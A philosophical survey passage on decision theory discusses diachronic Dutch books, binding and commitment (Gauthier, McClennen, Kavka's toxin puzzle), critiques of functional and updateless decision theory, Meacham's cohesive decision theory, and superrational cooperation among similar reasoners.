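In 1991, David Christensen attacked diachronic Dutch books with a case about a married couple, which Easwaran and Stern retell in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. A husband puts the chance of rain at 25%, and his wife puts it at 50%. A bookie bets $1 to the husband's $3 that it will rain, and $2 to the wife's $2 that it won't. Each spouse thinks their own bet is fair. If it rains, the bookie collects $3 from the husband and pays the wife $2. If it stays dry, he collects $2 from the wife and pays the husband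 $1. The couple lose $1 either way, but nobody concludes that husbands and wives must agree about the weather. Christensen infers that diachronic Dutch books prove too much.

Easwaran and Stern think the couple may be under some pressure after all. In their view, arguments from sure loss apply to any collection of people or time-slices that shares something of value and can coordinate to pursue it. Time-slices of one person usually meet both conditions and strangers usually meet neither, though both generalizations have exceptions. Members who can't share enough information to cohere perfectly should come as close as they can.

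Easwaran and Stern write about beliefs, but their conditions also help to sort the cases in which another version's endorsement might matter. The ten deciders in Psy-Kosh's puzzle all want the largest donation and could agree on an answer before the toss, so they have good reason to stick to "nay". The heads and tails selves in counterfactual mugging want money in different worlds and cannot coordinate. This reply to Christensen therefore supports some deference to other versions, but gives little support for it in counterfactual mugging, where it seems strangest.

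### People who cannot bind themselves

The hitchhiker's failure looks worse than a $5 loss, because he dies in the desert. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) offers a defence of agents like him, starting with a puzzle about an apple.

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she decides on all of them within an hour. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking any given piece gets her more apple and still lets her stay. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have that piece too. The same reasoning applies to every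 piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

If Eve can bind herself irrevocably, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, and is sure that none of her choices influences the later ones, Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that she is "rationally required to eject herself from the Garden". Resolving to stop at a million wouldn't help, because at piece 1,000,001 she would have a good reason to go on. They try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite row of advisers, each responsible for one piece and devoted to her interests. Each adviser should recommend taking his piece, because he can't affect what the others do, so their joint advice is disastrous even though none of them has made a mistake.

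Arntzenius and colleagues deny that rationality has rules for whole sequences of choices beyond the rules for single choices. A person faces only one decision at a time, and if she gets each one right, she is rational by the standards of decision theory. Eve lacks the useful power to bind herself in advance, which they count as bad luck. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker dies because he cannot commit himself to paying. If the stranger could offer him a contract that would take $100 from his bank account on arrival, then by causal decision theory he should sign it.

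In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that we should reject this defence. One obvious reply is that the hitchhiker needs a contract only because his own decision rule will make him reconsider in town. A traveller who simply pays has no need to be bound. Arntzenius and colleagues could answer that forming a plan and then following it without further thought is a psychological ability, like a good memory, and that someone may lack it while reasoning perfectly well. This seems right about Eve, who could have the ability or not, but it is less convincing about an agent designed from scratch, whose maker decides whether it will reconsider.

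Eve's case is also a problem for the view that she should follow the best plan, because she has no best plan. For any finite number of pieces, taking one more is better. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek consider several solutions, including binding. They conclude that if these fail, cases like Eve's show that arguments from sure loss are invalid, since ordinary dominance reasoning exposes her to exploitation although nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences.

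Being able to bind yourself can even do harm. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box. You may also decide by tossing a coin, and the predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. Before the opaque box is opened, you must bet on whether the predictor was right about how many boxes you took. If you bet that she was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that she was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25.

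On the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, an agent who makes the two choices separately should take one box and bet that the predictor was right, which brings in $125. An agent who has to make both choices at once can't stably choose that plan, because once he is sure of it, he is also sure that the $100 is there, and taking both boxes while betting against the predictor then appears to be worth $175. The only plan he can stably choose is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. That plan is worth $75 on average, so being able to bind himself leaves him $50 worse off.

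This should weaken the impression that an agent always does better by choosing a whole plan in advance. But it doesn't count against all updateless agents, because one that treated its plan as evidence of the prediction would choose to take one box and bet on the predictor, and would collect $125.

### A bomb in plain view

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill published a case against functional decision theory (FDT) in which following an earlier self's wishes would kill you. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, which you can see and which will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and put nothing in either box if she predicted you would take Left. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she expected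 you to take Right. You are alone in the universe and nobody will ever predict your choices again, so your choice can't affect your reputation or future dealings.

Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. But calculated before the prediction is made, a policy of taking Left even when you see a bomb there has the lower expected cost. Suppose you value your life at $1,000,000, as the hitchhiker did. Under this policy you die only if the predictor makes a mistake, so the expected cost is $1,000,000 divided by a trillion trillion, or a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. A policy of taking Right costs $100, so it would be better only if you valued your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. A self who knew the rules but not the prediction would therefore endorse taking Left, so an updateless agent takes Left and burns to death.

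MacAskill thinks this is enough to show that the theory is wrong, because you know the bomb is there and can pay a small sum to live.

An updateless agent would reply that the story is about the one person in a trillion trillion for whom the policy goes badly. If a trillion trillion people would all take Left, on average one of them burns and the rest pay nothing, whereas if they would all take Right, every one of them pays. Critics may answer that a good policy can still have exceptions. Wearing a seat belt is wise because seat belts save lives on average, but a driver trapped by hers in a burning car should still cut it if she can. The updateless agent can respond that being someone who would cut the belt in a fire doesn't make fires more likely, whereas being someone who would take Right on seeing a bomb causes the predictor to put one in Left.

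That difference is real, and it explains why, before the prediction, you might have wanted to be someone who takes Left. But it doesn't obviously give you a reason to take Left once you are looking at the bomb, when you can gain nothing from having been that sort of person. If the endorsement criterion applies here, someone should die in agony for a saving that went to people in other possible worlds. Anyone who accepts the word "sometimes" in the criterion can decline to apply it here, but would then need to explain how the hitchhiker's case differs.

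### The best agent to be and the best thing to do

Schwarz refereed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's paper on FDT and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. *On Functional Decision Theory* starts with a smaller sacrifice. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

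Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an argument, since Yudkowsky and Soares would call it irrational to pay and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He therefore turns to their claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who already face a blackmailer, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Among people who see a million dollars in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. FDT agents do better only if we also count the situations that their dispositions help them avoid or reach. Schwarz thinks an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build should count this way, but he doesn't think the result tells an existing agent what to do.

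Even the engineer might not choose FDT, since it would be foolish to build FDT agents if somebody punished them and rewarded CDT agents. In the ordinary world, Schwarz would rather give a CDT agent different preferences. If each of two cloned prisoners cares as much about the other's sentence as her own, keeping quiet is best by ordinary reasoning. If a blackmailer's victim is too proud to give in even to avoid ruin, refusing is best for him, and blackmailers will learn to leave him alone. Such agents have reasons now to do what the endorsement criterion is meant to recommend. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor, but Schwarz points out that people practically never meet one.

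Another of his cases concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that fatherhood would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his own father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT told people in this position not to have children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, and he has a worse life than a CDT agent would have had. The endorsement criterion does a little better. His father counts as a version of him if they reason alike, but gains nothing from a grandchild in the story, and so has no reason to endorse the choice. To find a version who does endorse it, we would have to imagine the son before he knew whether he would be born.

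In the comments, one reader argued that if the predictor is perfect, most of the situations in which FDT agents do worse can't arise, because a perfect blackmailer would never approach someone who will refuse. If the predictor is very good but imperfect, the reader said, those situations are rare and FDT agents still do better on average. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test. He would compare decision theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how anyone came to face them, though he granted that he couldn't prove his test was better.

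Another commenter passed on a reply from LessWrong, which said that the person who seems to be facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of you, and that refusing to pay makes that version hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He is surely right that a real person can't become hypothetical by refusing to pay. The reply is more promising if it means that you can't tell whether you are the victim or part of the blackmailer's simulation. But then refusing could be the best act by your present beliefs, and you wouldn't need another version's endorsement.

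### Losses from a standpoint you have left

Most of these critics favour CDT. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), a post on LessWrong, shows that someone can accept evidential reasoning and still refuse to choose from an earlier self's standpoint. It answers the philosopher Rachael Briggs's 2010 argument from sure loss.

Experimenters toss a fair coin on Sunday and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell one awakening from another. Before she goes to sleep, they offer her a bet that wins $15.02 on heads and loses $14.99 on tails. Each time she wakes, they offer her another that loses $19.99 on heads and wins $5.01 on tails. (The odd cents are there to make each bet slightly favourable.)

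On one theory of self-locating belief, Beauty should think tails twice as likely as heads whenever she wakes. If she follows EDT, she also takes her choice as evidence of what she does on any other awakening, so she expects to win the second bet twice if the coin landed tails. Accepting it then has an expected value of ⅔ × $10.02 − ⅓ × $19.99, or just under two cents. She accepts both kinds of bet and loses $4.97 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

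DiGiovanni's answer depends on whether Beauty can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she has nothing to update on yet and sees that the two bets together guarantee a loss, so she commits to taking only the first. EDT with updating recommends this, and nobody exploits her. If she can't commit, then when she wakes she believes tails is likely enough to make the second bet worth taking. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse it just because the two bets together looked bad on Sunday, since she isn't choosing on Sunday and the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

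One objection is that Beauty is inconsistent, because she would commit in advance to ignoring her updated beliefs, but acts on them if she can't commit beforehand. DiGiovanni replies that EDT ranks the acts available to an agent. A commitment removes some of those acts, so Beauty has different options in the two cases, and choosing differently is not inconsistent.

DiGiovanni also argues that agents who refuse to update when they wake can still face sure losses. The proof that these agents choose well by Sunday's standards assumes that other agents act exactly as they do if and only if those others are in the same epistemic situation, and that the waking agents value the others' payoffs as highly as their own. He cites a case from Vincent Conitzer (2017) in which the first assumption plausibly fails and the agent loses money for certain. This objection is fair against people who combine EDT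 with a refusal to update on waking, but it is weaker against a fully updateless agent. She compares whole policies by her prior beliefs, so she would never pick one that was sure to lose if she could turn down every bet.

DiGiovanni says he can't call an agent wrong for taking it as a basic principle that her choices should be best by her prior beliefs. He objects only to the claim that Beauty's losses establish this principle, since they count against Beauty only if Sunday's standards still apply on Monday. Once in town, the hitchhiker could say the same about the standards he had in the desert, although a driver who foresaw this reasoning would have left him there. An agent who follows DiGiovanni will bind herself in advance whenever she has the chance, but if Omega first tells her about the game after the coin has landed heads, she will keep her $100.

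## Acting as an earlier self would have committed you to act

At the cash machine, the hitchhiker can remember that a few hours ago he badly wanted to be someone who would pay. Long before anyone wrote about updatelessness, philosophers were arguing about whether such a memory can give a person a reason to act. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen thought it could, but under stricter conditions than UDT's.

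### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Thomas Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who understands why people make agreements but asks why he should keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) answers him by comparing two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for his own utility. A constrained maximizer does the same, except that she gives up possible gains to keep fair, mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to do likewise. When it is her turn to keep a bargain, she asks whether it was fair and whether her partner shares this disposition, without asking whether she could get more by cheating.

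Gauthier thinks a constrained maximizer can expect to do better than a straightforward one, because people will make agreements with her that they wouldn't make with a straightforward maximizer. This depends on how well they can tell the two apart. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. Suppose half the population is of each kind. If constrained maximizers recognise each other nine times in ten, and straightforward maximizers fool them one time in ten, the constrained average 3.3 a game and the straightforward 2.4. If straightforward maximizers fool them four times in ten instead, the constrained average 3.15 and the straightforward 3.6, so it is no longer better to be constrained.

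MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines the more disputed part of the argument in two steps: it is rational to acquire the disposition because of its benefits, and once you have it, it is rational to act on it. As the philosopher Stephen Darwall describes it, Gauthier concludes that constrained maximization is the correct theory of rational conduct, not merely a beneficial one to believe. Critics can accept the first step and reject the second. Similarly, if somebody offered you a million dollars to believe that the Earth is flat, you might have good reason to take a pill that made you believe it, but the belief would still be false.

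Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, applies the aim of having your life go as well as possible to how you deliberate, rather than to each act. As MacIntosh explains Gauthier's reasoning in another paper, the correct way of deliberating is the one that makes your life go best, and it determines what you should intend and do. So if people who honour certain commitments have better lives, a rational person will honour them without testing each act against the aim.

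Gauthier also specifies which commitments these are, in a passage that Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*. It is rational to carry out a commitment provided that you expect your life to go better as a result than it would have gone if you had made no commitment at all. This condition divides the earlier cases, even if we suppose that everyone in them committed themselves in advance:

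| Commitment | If you carry it out | If you had never made it | Gauthier's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the driver in town | $999,900 | $0 | met |
| Alice's revenge, after Bob has stolen from her anyway | −$550 | −$50 | not met |
| Paying Omega after heads | −$100 | $0 | not met |

By the time the traveller reaches town, his commitment to pay the driver has already got him the ride, and he is far better off for having made it. Alice's threat, however, has failed, and the commitment to pay Omega has turned out to be a losing bet. An updateless agent would honour all three, because it judges them by what they were worth before anyone knew the outcome. Gauthier's agent checks again at the time of acting whether he is better off for having made the commitment, so he pays the driver but not Omega.

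Even this narrower rule can require a great deal. Parfit (2001) imagines a man who has made himself into a "threat-ignorer". Somebody now threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. He would have died some time ago without this disposition, so on balance it has made his life go better. Parfit points out that on Gauthier's view the man should refuse and be blown to pieces. Parfit allows that the view has some appeal when applied to promises. But this man owes nobody anything, and he keeps the years he has already gained whatever he does now. The hitchhiker, too, has already had his ride once he is in town. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay but the threat-ignorer should save himself needs a reason that doesn't depend only on whether the commitment was worth having.

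### McClennen's resolute chooser

McClennen was interested in people who can foresee that they will later want to abandon their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general difficulty that a series of choices may serve your concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

Myopic choosers do whatever looks best at each moment. Sophisticated choosers predict what they will want later and plan around it, if necessary by paying to restrict their options. Resolute choosers carry out a plan because they settled on it earlier. Suppose the hitchhiker in the desert could buy a $50 bond that made the payment automatic on arrival. A sophisticated traveller would buy it and end up with $999,850, while a resolute traveller would make the payment without the bond and end up with $999,900.

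McClennen asks the agent to treat the earlier decision as settled when the time comes to act. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* describes the earlier self as a controlling self and the later one as not completely independent of it. McClennen thinks the later self has an incentive to go along because resolve makes both of them better off. Both the man in the desert and the man in town would rather not have spent $50 on a bond. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) makes the same complaint about groups. The standard theory treats rules as mere maxims, which people may set aside when following them no longer benefits them, so they have to settle for a second-best outcome.

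This justification works only if the later self also benefits from the plan. In counterfactual mugging, the self who has just seen heads would have been better off without the plan, so a plan that has to be defensible at both times can't include paying. Hedden could also object that the man in town can no longer be left behind and would rather keep the $100, even though he is better off than if he had been left behind.

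### Intending to drink a toxin

Gauthier and McClennen both assume that a person can form the resolve. Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) gives a reason to doubt this. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you do. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you would drink it.

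You might plan to form the intention tonight and change your mind in the morning, but someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink the toxin. Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests making it costly not to drink, for example by agreeing to give all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids this, along with hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. By midnight you are gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin."

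Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. He thinks they are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and you know that tomorrow afternoon you will have a good reason not to drink and none to drink. The million dollars gives you a reason to *intend* to drink, but it is the wrong kind of reason, just as a bribe is the wrong kind of reason for believing something. If Kavka is right, his argument supports Parfit's claim that the never self-denying man can't simply decide in the desert to pay.

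On Gauthier's condition, you have a reason to drink the toxin, because intending to drink it and then doing so leaves you with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than you would have done with no commitment. You can form the intention because you know that you will have this reason. This works only if a commitment can give you a reason for an act that brings you no further benefit, and the toxin puzzle can't establish that on its own. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's answers and assesses the lessons Kavka drew. Rudy-Hiller's *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (2019) notes that philosophers still disagree about what exactly stops you from forming the intention.

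Perhaps nothing stops certain people from intending to drink. Kavka mentions those who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. That pride gives them a present reason to drink, so the endorsement criterion doesn't cover them. A man who always does what he decided the night before, out of habit, might be a better example. He could intend to drink without expecting to have any reason to, because he knows he won't reconsider.

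The puzzle also differs from the hitchhiker problem in what earns the reward. The driver cares whether the traveller will pay, while the billionaire cares only whether you intend, at midnight, to drink the toxin. Someone who sincerely intended to drink it, then sensibly changed his mind the next day, would keep the million and his health. So even if the puzzle shows that being able to form such intentions would be useful, it doesn't show that people who carry them out do better.

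### Cohesive decision theory

In his reply to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Meacham describes a rule that requires no resolve. They excuse a decision theory for losses that its followers could have avoided by binding themselves. Meacham compares this excuse with one that some philosophers have made for CDT in a different kind of case.

A man must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city she expects him to choose. Once he settles on one city, CDT favours the other. In Reed Richter's version, he starts halfway between them, an hour from each, and in five hours jackals will come to eat anyone still outside. He walks towards one city until he becomes more confident that Death is there, then turns round and does the same with the other. He wastes four hours like this before heading for whichever city is nearer. The excuse for CDT is that it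 would have given him stable advice if he could have chosen with a random device that Death couldn't predict.

Meacham answers that a man with such a device faces a different problem, in which he has extra options and a 50% chance of survival. Advice that would have been fine there can still be bad here. Omniscience would be useful too, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice to people who lack it. The ability to bind yourself is another extra option, so the same objection applies. Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if no rule could have avoided it without binding. He then produces a rule that does avoid such results. It works as follows:

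1. Take your initial credences, meaning the probabilities you gave to the various ways the world might be before you learned anything.
2. Consider every *comprehensive strategy*, a rule that assigns an act to each decision problem you could face, and find the one with the highest expected utility by those credences.
3. Do whatever that strategy assigns to the problem you are facing now.

Meacham calls this *cohesive decision theory*. The value of a strategy S is

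CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here *w* is a possible world, *ic* is the initial credence in that world given that you follow S, and *iu* is the initial utility of that world. The colon can stand for either causal or evidential supposition, so the theory has a causal version and an evidential version.

A baseball bet that Meacham takes from Arntzenius illustrates the steps. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells an EDT agent whether he will win it. He prefers the Red Sox bet either way, since it wins $2 rather than $1 if he is told he will win, and loses $1 rather than $2 if he is told he will lose. He therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games.

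A cohesive agent follows the strategy that looked best before the predictor spoke. Always backing the Yankees has an expected gain of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents a game, while always backing the Red Sox has an expected loss of 70 cents a game. (The agent can't switch teams depending on the prediction, because for one result of the game neither prediction would come true.) So the agent backs the Yankees even after hearing that she will lose, and she can expect to win $7 over ten games. CDT also recommends backing the Yankees, for the simpler reason that the prediction has no effect on the game.

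The theory doesn't require the agent to have made a plan, foreseen the problem or had any willpower. It also lets her use what she has learned, since a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different evidence. Meacham gives a second formula for people who can't remember their initial credences or whose values have changed. It uses their current utilities and averages over what they now think their initial credences might have been. Suppose you are 60% sure that you would originally have given Omega's coin an even chance and 40% sure that you would have given tails no chance. Paying Omega is then worth 0.6 × $4,950 − 0.4 × $100, or $2,930.

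Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He thinks this complaint is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility in the standard way, the objector has assumed that the standard theory is right. Meacham argues that we should trust a theory if its advice is intuitively correct. That is fair, but then bad advice must count against his theory too. In one of his own examples, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. It evaluates the strategy by how good it would be to follow all of it, and ignores the likelihood that she won't.

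UDT 1.1 also ranks whole policies by prior beliefs, so it closely resembles cohesive decision theory. Wei Dai agrees that they are close but says cohesive decision theory lacks UDT's picture of the agent as an algorithm, which makes it more like an updateless version of EDT or CDT. This difference could matter in a bet on whether the trillionth digit of π is even. Philosophers usually define credences over possible worlds that exclude mathematical impossibilities, so one answer has zero probability from the start, and a cohesive agent has nothing to gain from paying Omega in the impossible case. A UDT program that hasn't computed the digit can give each answer a probability of one half. Dai also guessed that philosophers might resist both theories because people seem to have indexical values, which are preferences about what happens to "me, here, now", and UDT's way of defining utility leaves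 these out.

### Committing yourself at the first opportunity

An agent could also start with an ordinary theory and use it to justify becoming updateless. Let X be CDT, EDT or any other theory that updates before choosing. A follower of X can foresee problems in which she would now like her later self to act differently from how X will then recommend. She can't list all these problems in advance, but she can make a general commitment to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to act, had she known about them. The theory she then follows is called *Son of X*. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* explains that X itself recommends making this commitment as early as possible.

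For someone who has never met Omega, a commitment to pay on heads is worth $4,950 under both CDT and EDT. CDT favors it because it causes Omega to predict payment, and EDT favors it because it is evidence that Omega will predict payment. The agent doesn't need to accept any new principle about past selves. The same reasoning even covers the bet on π, provided she commits before learning the digit.

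But X recommends a commitment based on what the agent already believes when she makes it. Suppose she first thinks of becoming Son of X after Omega has told her that the coin landed heads. A commitment that covers this toss would cost her $100 and gain her nothing, so both CDT and EDT recommend leaving it out. She may pay the next time, but Son of X gives her no reason to pay in a problem she was already in when she committed.

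The timing of the prediction matters as well. Suppose that Omega predicts on Monday whether you would pay, that you commit yourself on Tuesday without having heard of the game, and that the coin lands on Wednesday. Omega is right 99% of the time. By Tuesday's beliefs, the two theories would value a commitment to pay in such a game differently:

- CDT: the commitment can't affect Monday's prediction. It adds a 50% chance of losing $100, so it is $50 worse than refusing, however likely it is that Omega predicted payment.
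- EDT: the commitment is evidence that Omega predicted payment. It is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × 0.99 × $10,000 = $4,900, and refusing is worth ½ × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50.

Son of CDT therefore refuses on Wednesday and Son of EDT pays. If the prediction had come after Tuesday, both would have paid. Becoming updateless doesn't remove the disagreement between CDT and EDT, because each agent still uses its original theory to judge what the commitment achieves.

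The argument also leaves open what happens when the time comes to pay. If the agent has made it impossible for herself to refuse, she no longer has a decision to make. If she has changed what she wants and would now hate to break the commitment, she has a present reason to pay. She satisfies the endorsement criterion only if she can still refuse, has no such feelings, and pays because of what she decided on Tuesday. Under X, she is right to become such a person, but the payment is still a mistake. Gauthier tried to close this gap in 1986.

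### Calling it commitment instead of decision

One proposal is to accept this gap and present UDT and its relatives as *commitment theory* instead of decision theory. Commitment theory would be the study of how people should bind their later selves to irrational acts, with decision theory still used to judge which acts are rational. A person would make a single "great commitment", as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He would then pay the driver, and would even take the box with the bomb in it, while agreeing with Schwarz that taking it is irrational.

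The proposal resolves much of the disagreement. Followers of CDT already agree that committing yourself before a blackmailer chooses his victims can be beneficial, and they no longer have to accept that giving up $100 for nothing is rational or that anyone can change the past.

It is less convincing when it presents the great commitment as good by definition. Some acts would have been good to commit to last year but are bad to commit to today, such as paying Omega when it is already in front of you and the coin has landed heads. A commitment made now is certain to be worthwhile only if it leaves out such cases, and then it is just Son of X, with the same two limits. Supporters reply that the second limit hardly matters for people, since nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. That is probably true, but it is less obviously true of a computer program that somebody could have run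 beforehand.

The proposal also relies on the feelings it was supposed to do without. In its retelling of the bomb story, the doomed man reaches for the safe box but can't bring himself to take it, because he would hate himself for betraying his past self. This makes his behaviour easier to understand by giving him a present reason for it. A man with no such loyalty would have been free to save himself.

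### Commitments that nobody made

In most of the problems that interest decision theorists, you get no warning. In Newcomb's problem, you usually hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so you had no chance to resolve to take only one. A theory that counts only actual resolutions therefore implies that you should take both. Cohesive decision theory and UDT avoid this by basing the choice on what you would have committed yourself to. McClennen himself, in a footnote to his 1990 book on dynamic choice, left open the possibility that what you would have resolved is relevant too.

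A commitment you made can cover a case you never considered. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* gives the example of Phoebe, who never promised to drive Timothy to the hospital but should act as though she had, because she earlier committed herself to being his friend and friends do this sort of thing. Someone who had really made the great commitment could likewise say that it covers a predictor they didn't expect. But Phoebe actually made her commitment, and she presumably still cares about Timothy.

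It is harder to see how a purely imaginary commitment could bind anyone. Suppose a woman would have sold her house last year for $200,000 if a buyer had asked. Nobody asked, and the house is now worth $300,000. A buyer today can't demand the old price just because she would have accepted it then. She never promised to sell, and no one relied on her willingness to.

A defender of UDT can answer that Omega did rely on what you would do. But its prediction didn't depend on whether you had ever made a promise. An agent who would pay without having committed herself collects the $10,000 on tails just as surely as one who signed a contract. Imagining a commitment is therefore a sensible way to work out which policy was best before the toss, but it doesn't turn that policy into a promise. Someone who has seen heads may doubt that the policy's earlier value still gives her a reason to pay. If so,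 learning that she would have committed herself if anyone had asked gives her no further reason.

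## Acting for versions that exist elsewhere or that you care about

A copy of you that actually exists gives you a reason to act that is harder to dismiss than a promise you never made. If another player elsewhere is reasoning as you do about the same choice, you may have reason to cooperate with him even without a commitment. You may also have reason to help a version of yourself in a branch that did not happen, if you care what happens there.

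### People who reason alike

In a 1983 essay reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each was to reply with C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", without consulting anyone, and the reply would count as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore make $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would make $95.

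One friend, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the letter because he wanted to cooperate and couldn't justify it. His choice wouldn't affect anybody else's, so he treated the others' replies as already fixed and defected, as CDT recommends. Hofstadter's answer is that a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. If reason alone determines the right reply to his letter, that reply must be the same for all twenty players. A player who sees this has only two outcomes to compare, $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects, and will cooperate. Hofstadter calls such players *superrational*.

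But a follower of CDT can agree that all rational players will choose alike, and expect them all to defect. Hofstadter gets from "we will all choose the same letter" to "so I should choose C" by treating a player's own choice as evidence of everyone else's, which CDT forbids. It is also doubtful that his friends reached their answers by reason alone. One of them tossed a coin and cooperated, so his reply was not evidence of what the other nineteen would choose.

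Carlsmith's case of two identical programs doesn't depend on any claim about rationality, since they would still match each other if they acted foolishly. If somebody offered one of them $10 million to write a different word on its whiteboard from its copy, it would fail. So it is no use telling such a program that it would do best to defect while its copy cooperates. Carlsmith also objects that a CDT agent who is nearly sure its copy will defect values cooperating at $10,000, when it would receive $1,000,000 if it did cooperate.

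A sceptic might say that whoever built the two programs controls the copy, and that the program itself does not. If the copying happens on Monday and the choice on Friday, the code already determined on Monday what both programs would do given Friday's inputs. Carlsmith accepts this but denies that it makes the choice pointless. In a deterministic world, next week is as fixed as last week, but people still sensibly deliberate about next week. He concludes that you can control something you cannot change, including part of the past. Whether to call this "control" may be a matter of taste, but an agent that knew it was about to cooperate would be foolish to expect anything other than the million.

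### How alike the other player must be

No two people are as alike as Carlsmith's programs, so it matters how much likeness is enough. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5 each for cooperating, 2 each for defecting, and 10 and 1 if only one player defects. Let *q* be the probability that the other player does the same as you, whichever you do. The expected values are:

- cooperating: 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q
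- defecting: 2q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 8q

Cooperating is better when 12q is greater than 9, where q is the probability that the other player matches your choice, so q must be above 75%. At 80%, cooperating is worth 4.2 and defecting is worth 3.6. At 70%, cooperating is worth 3.8 and defecting is worth 4.4.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Hofstadter's game, it is five-sevenths, or about 71%. In Carlsmith's, where each program can send $1,000,000 or keep $1,000, anything above 50.05% is enough.

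The words "whichever you do" are essential. Suppose the other player cooperates 95% of the time regardless of what you do. If you cooperate, he will match you 95% of the time, but cooperating is worth only 4.8 and defecting 9.6. His kindness makes him a good person to exploit, because your choice is no evidence about his. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives a formula that allows for this. It covers games in which you either give the other player a benefit or keep a smaller one for yourself. Cooperating pays if

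benefit given > benefit kept ÷ [P(C | C) − P(C | D)]

P(C | C) is the probability that the other player cooperates if you do, and P(C | D) is the probability that he cooperates if you defect. If he matches you 80% of the time either way, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so cooperating has the higher expected value only if the benefit you give is more than five-thirds of the one you keep by defecting.

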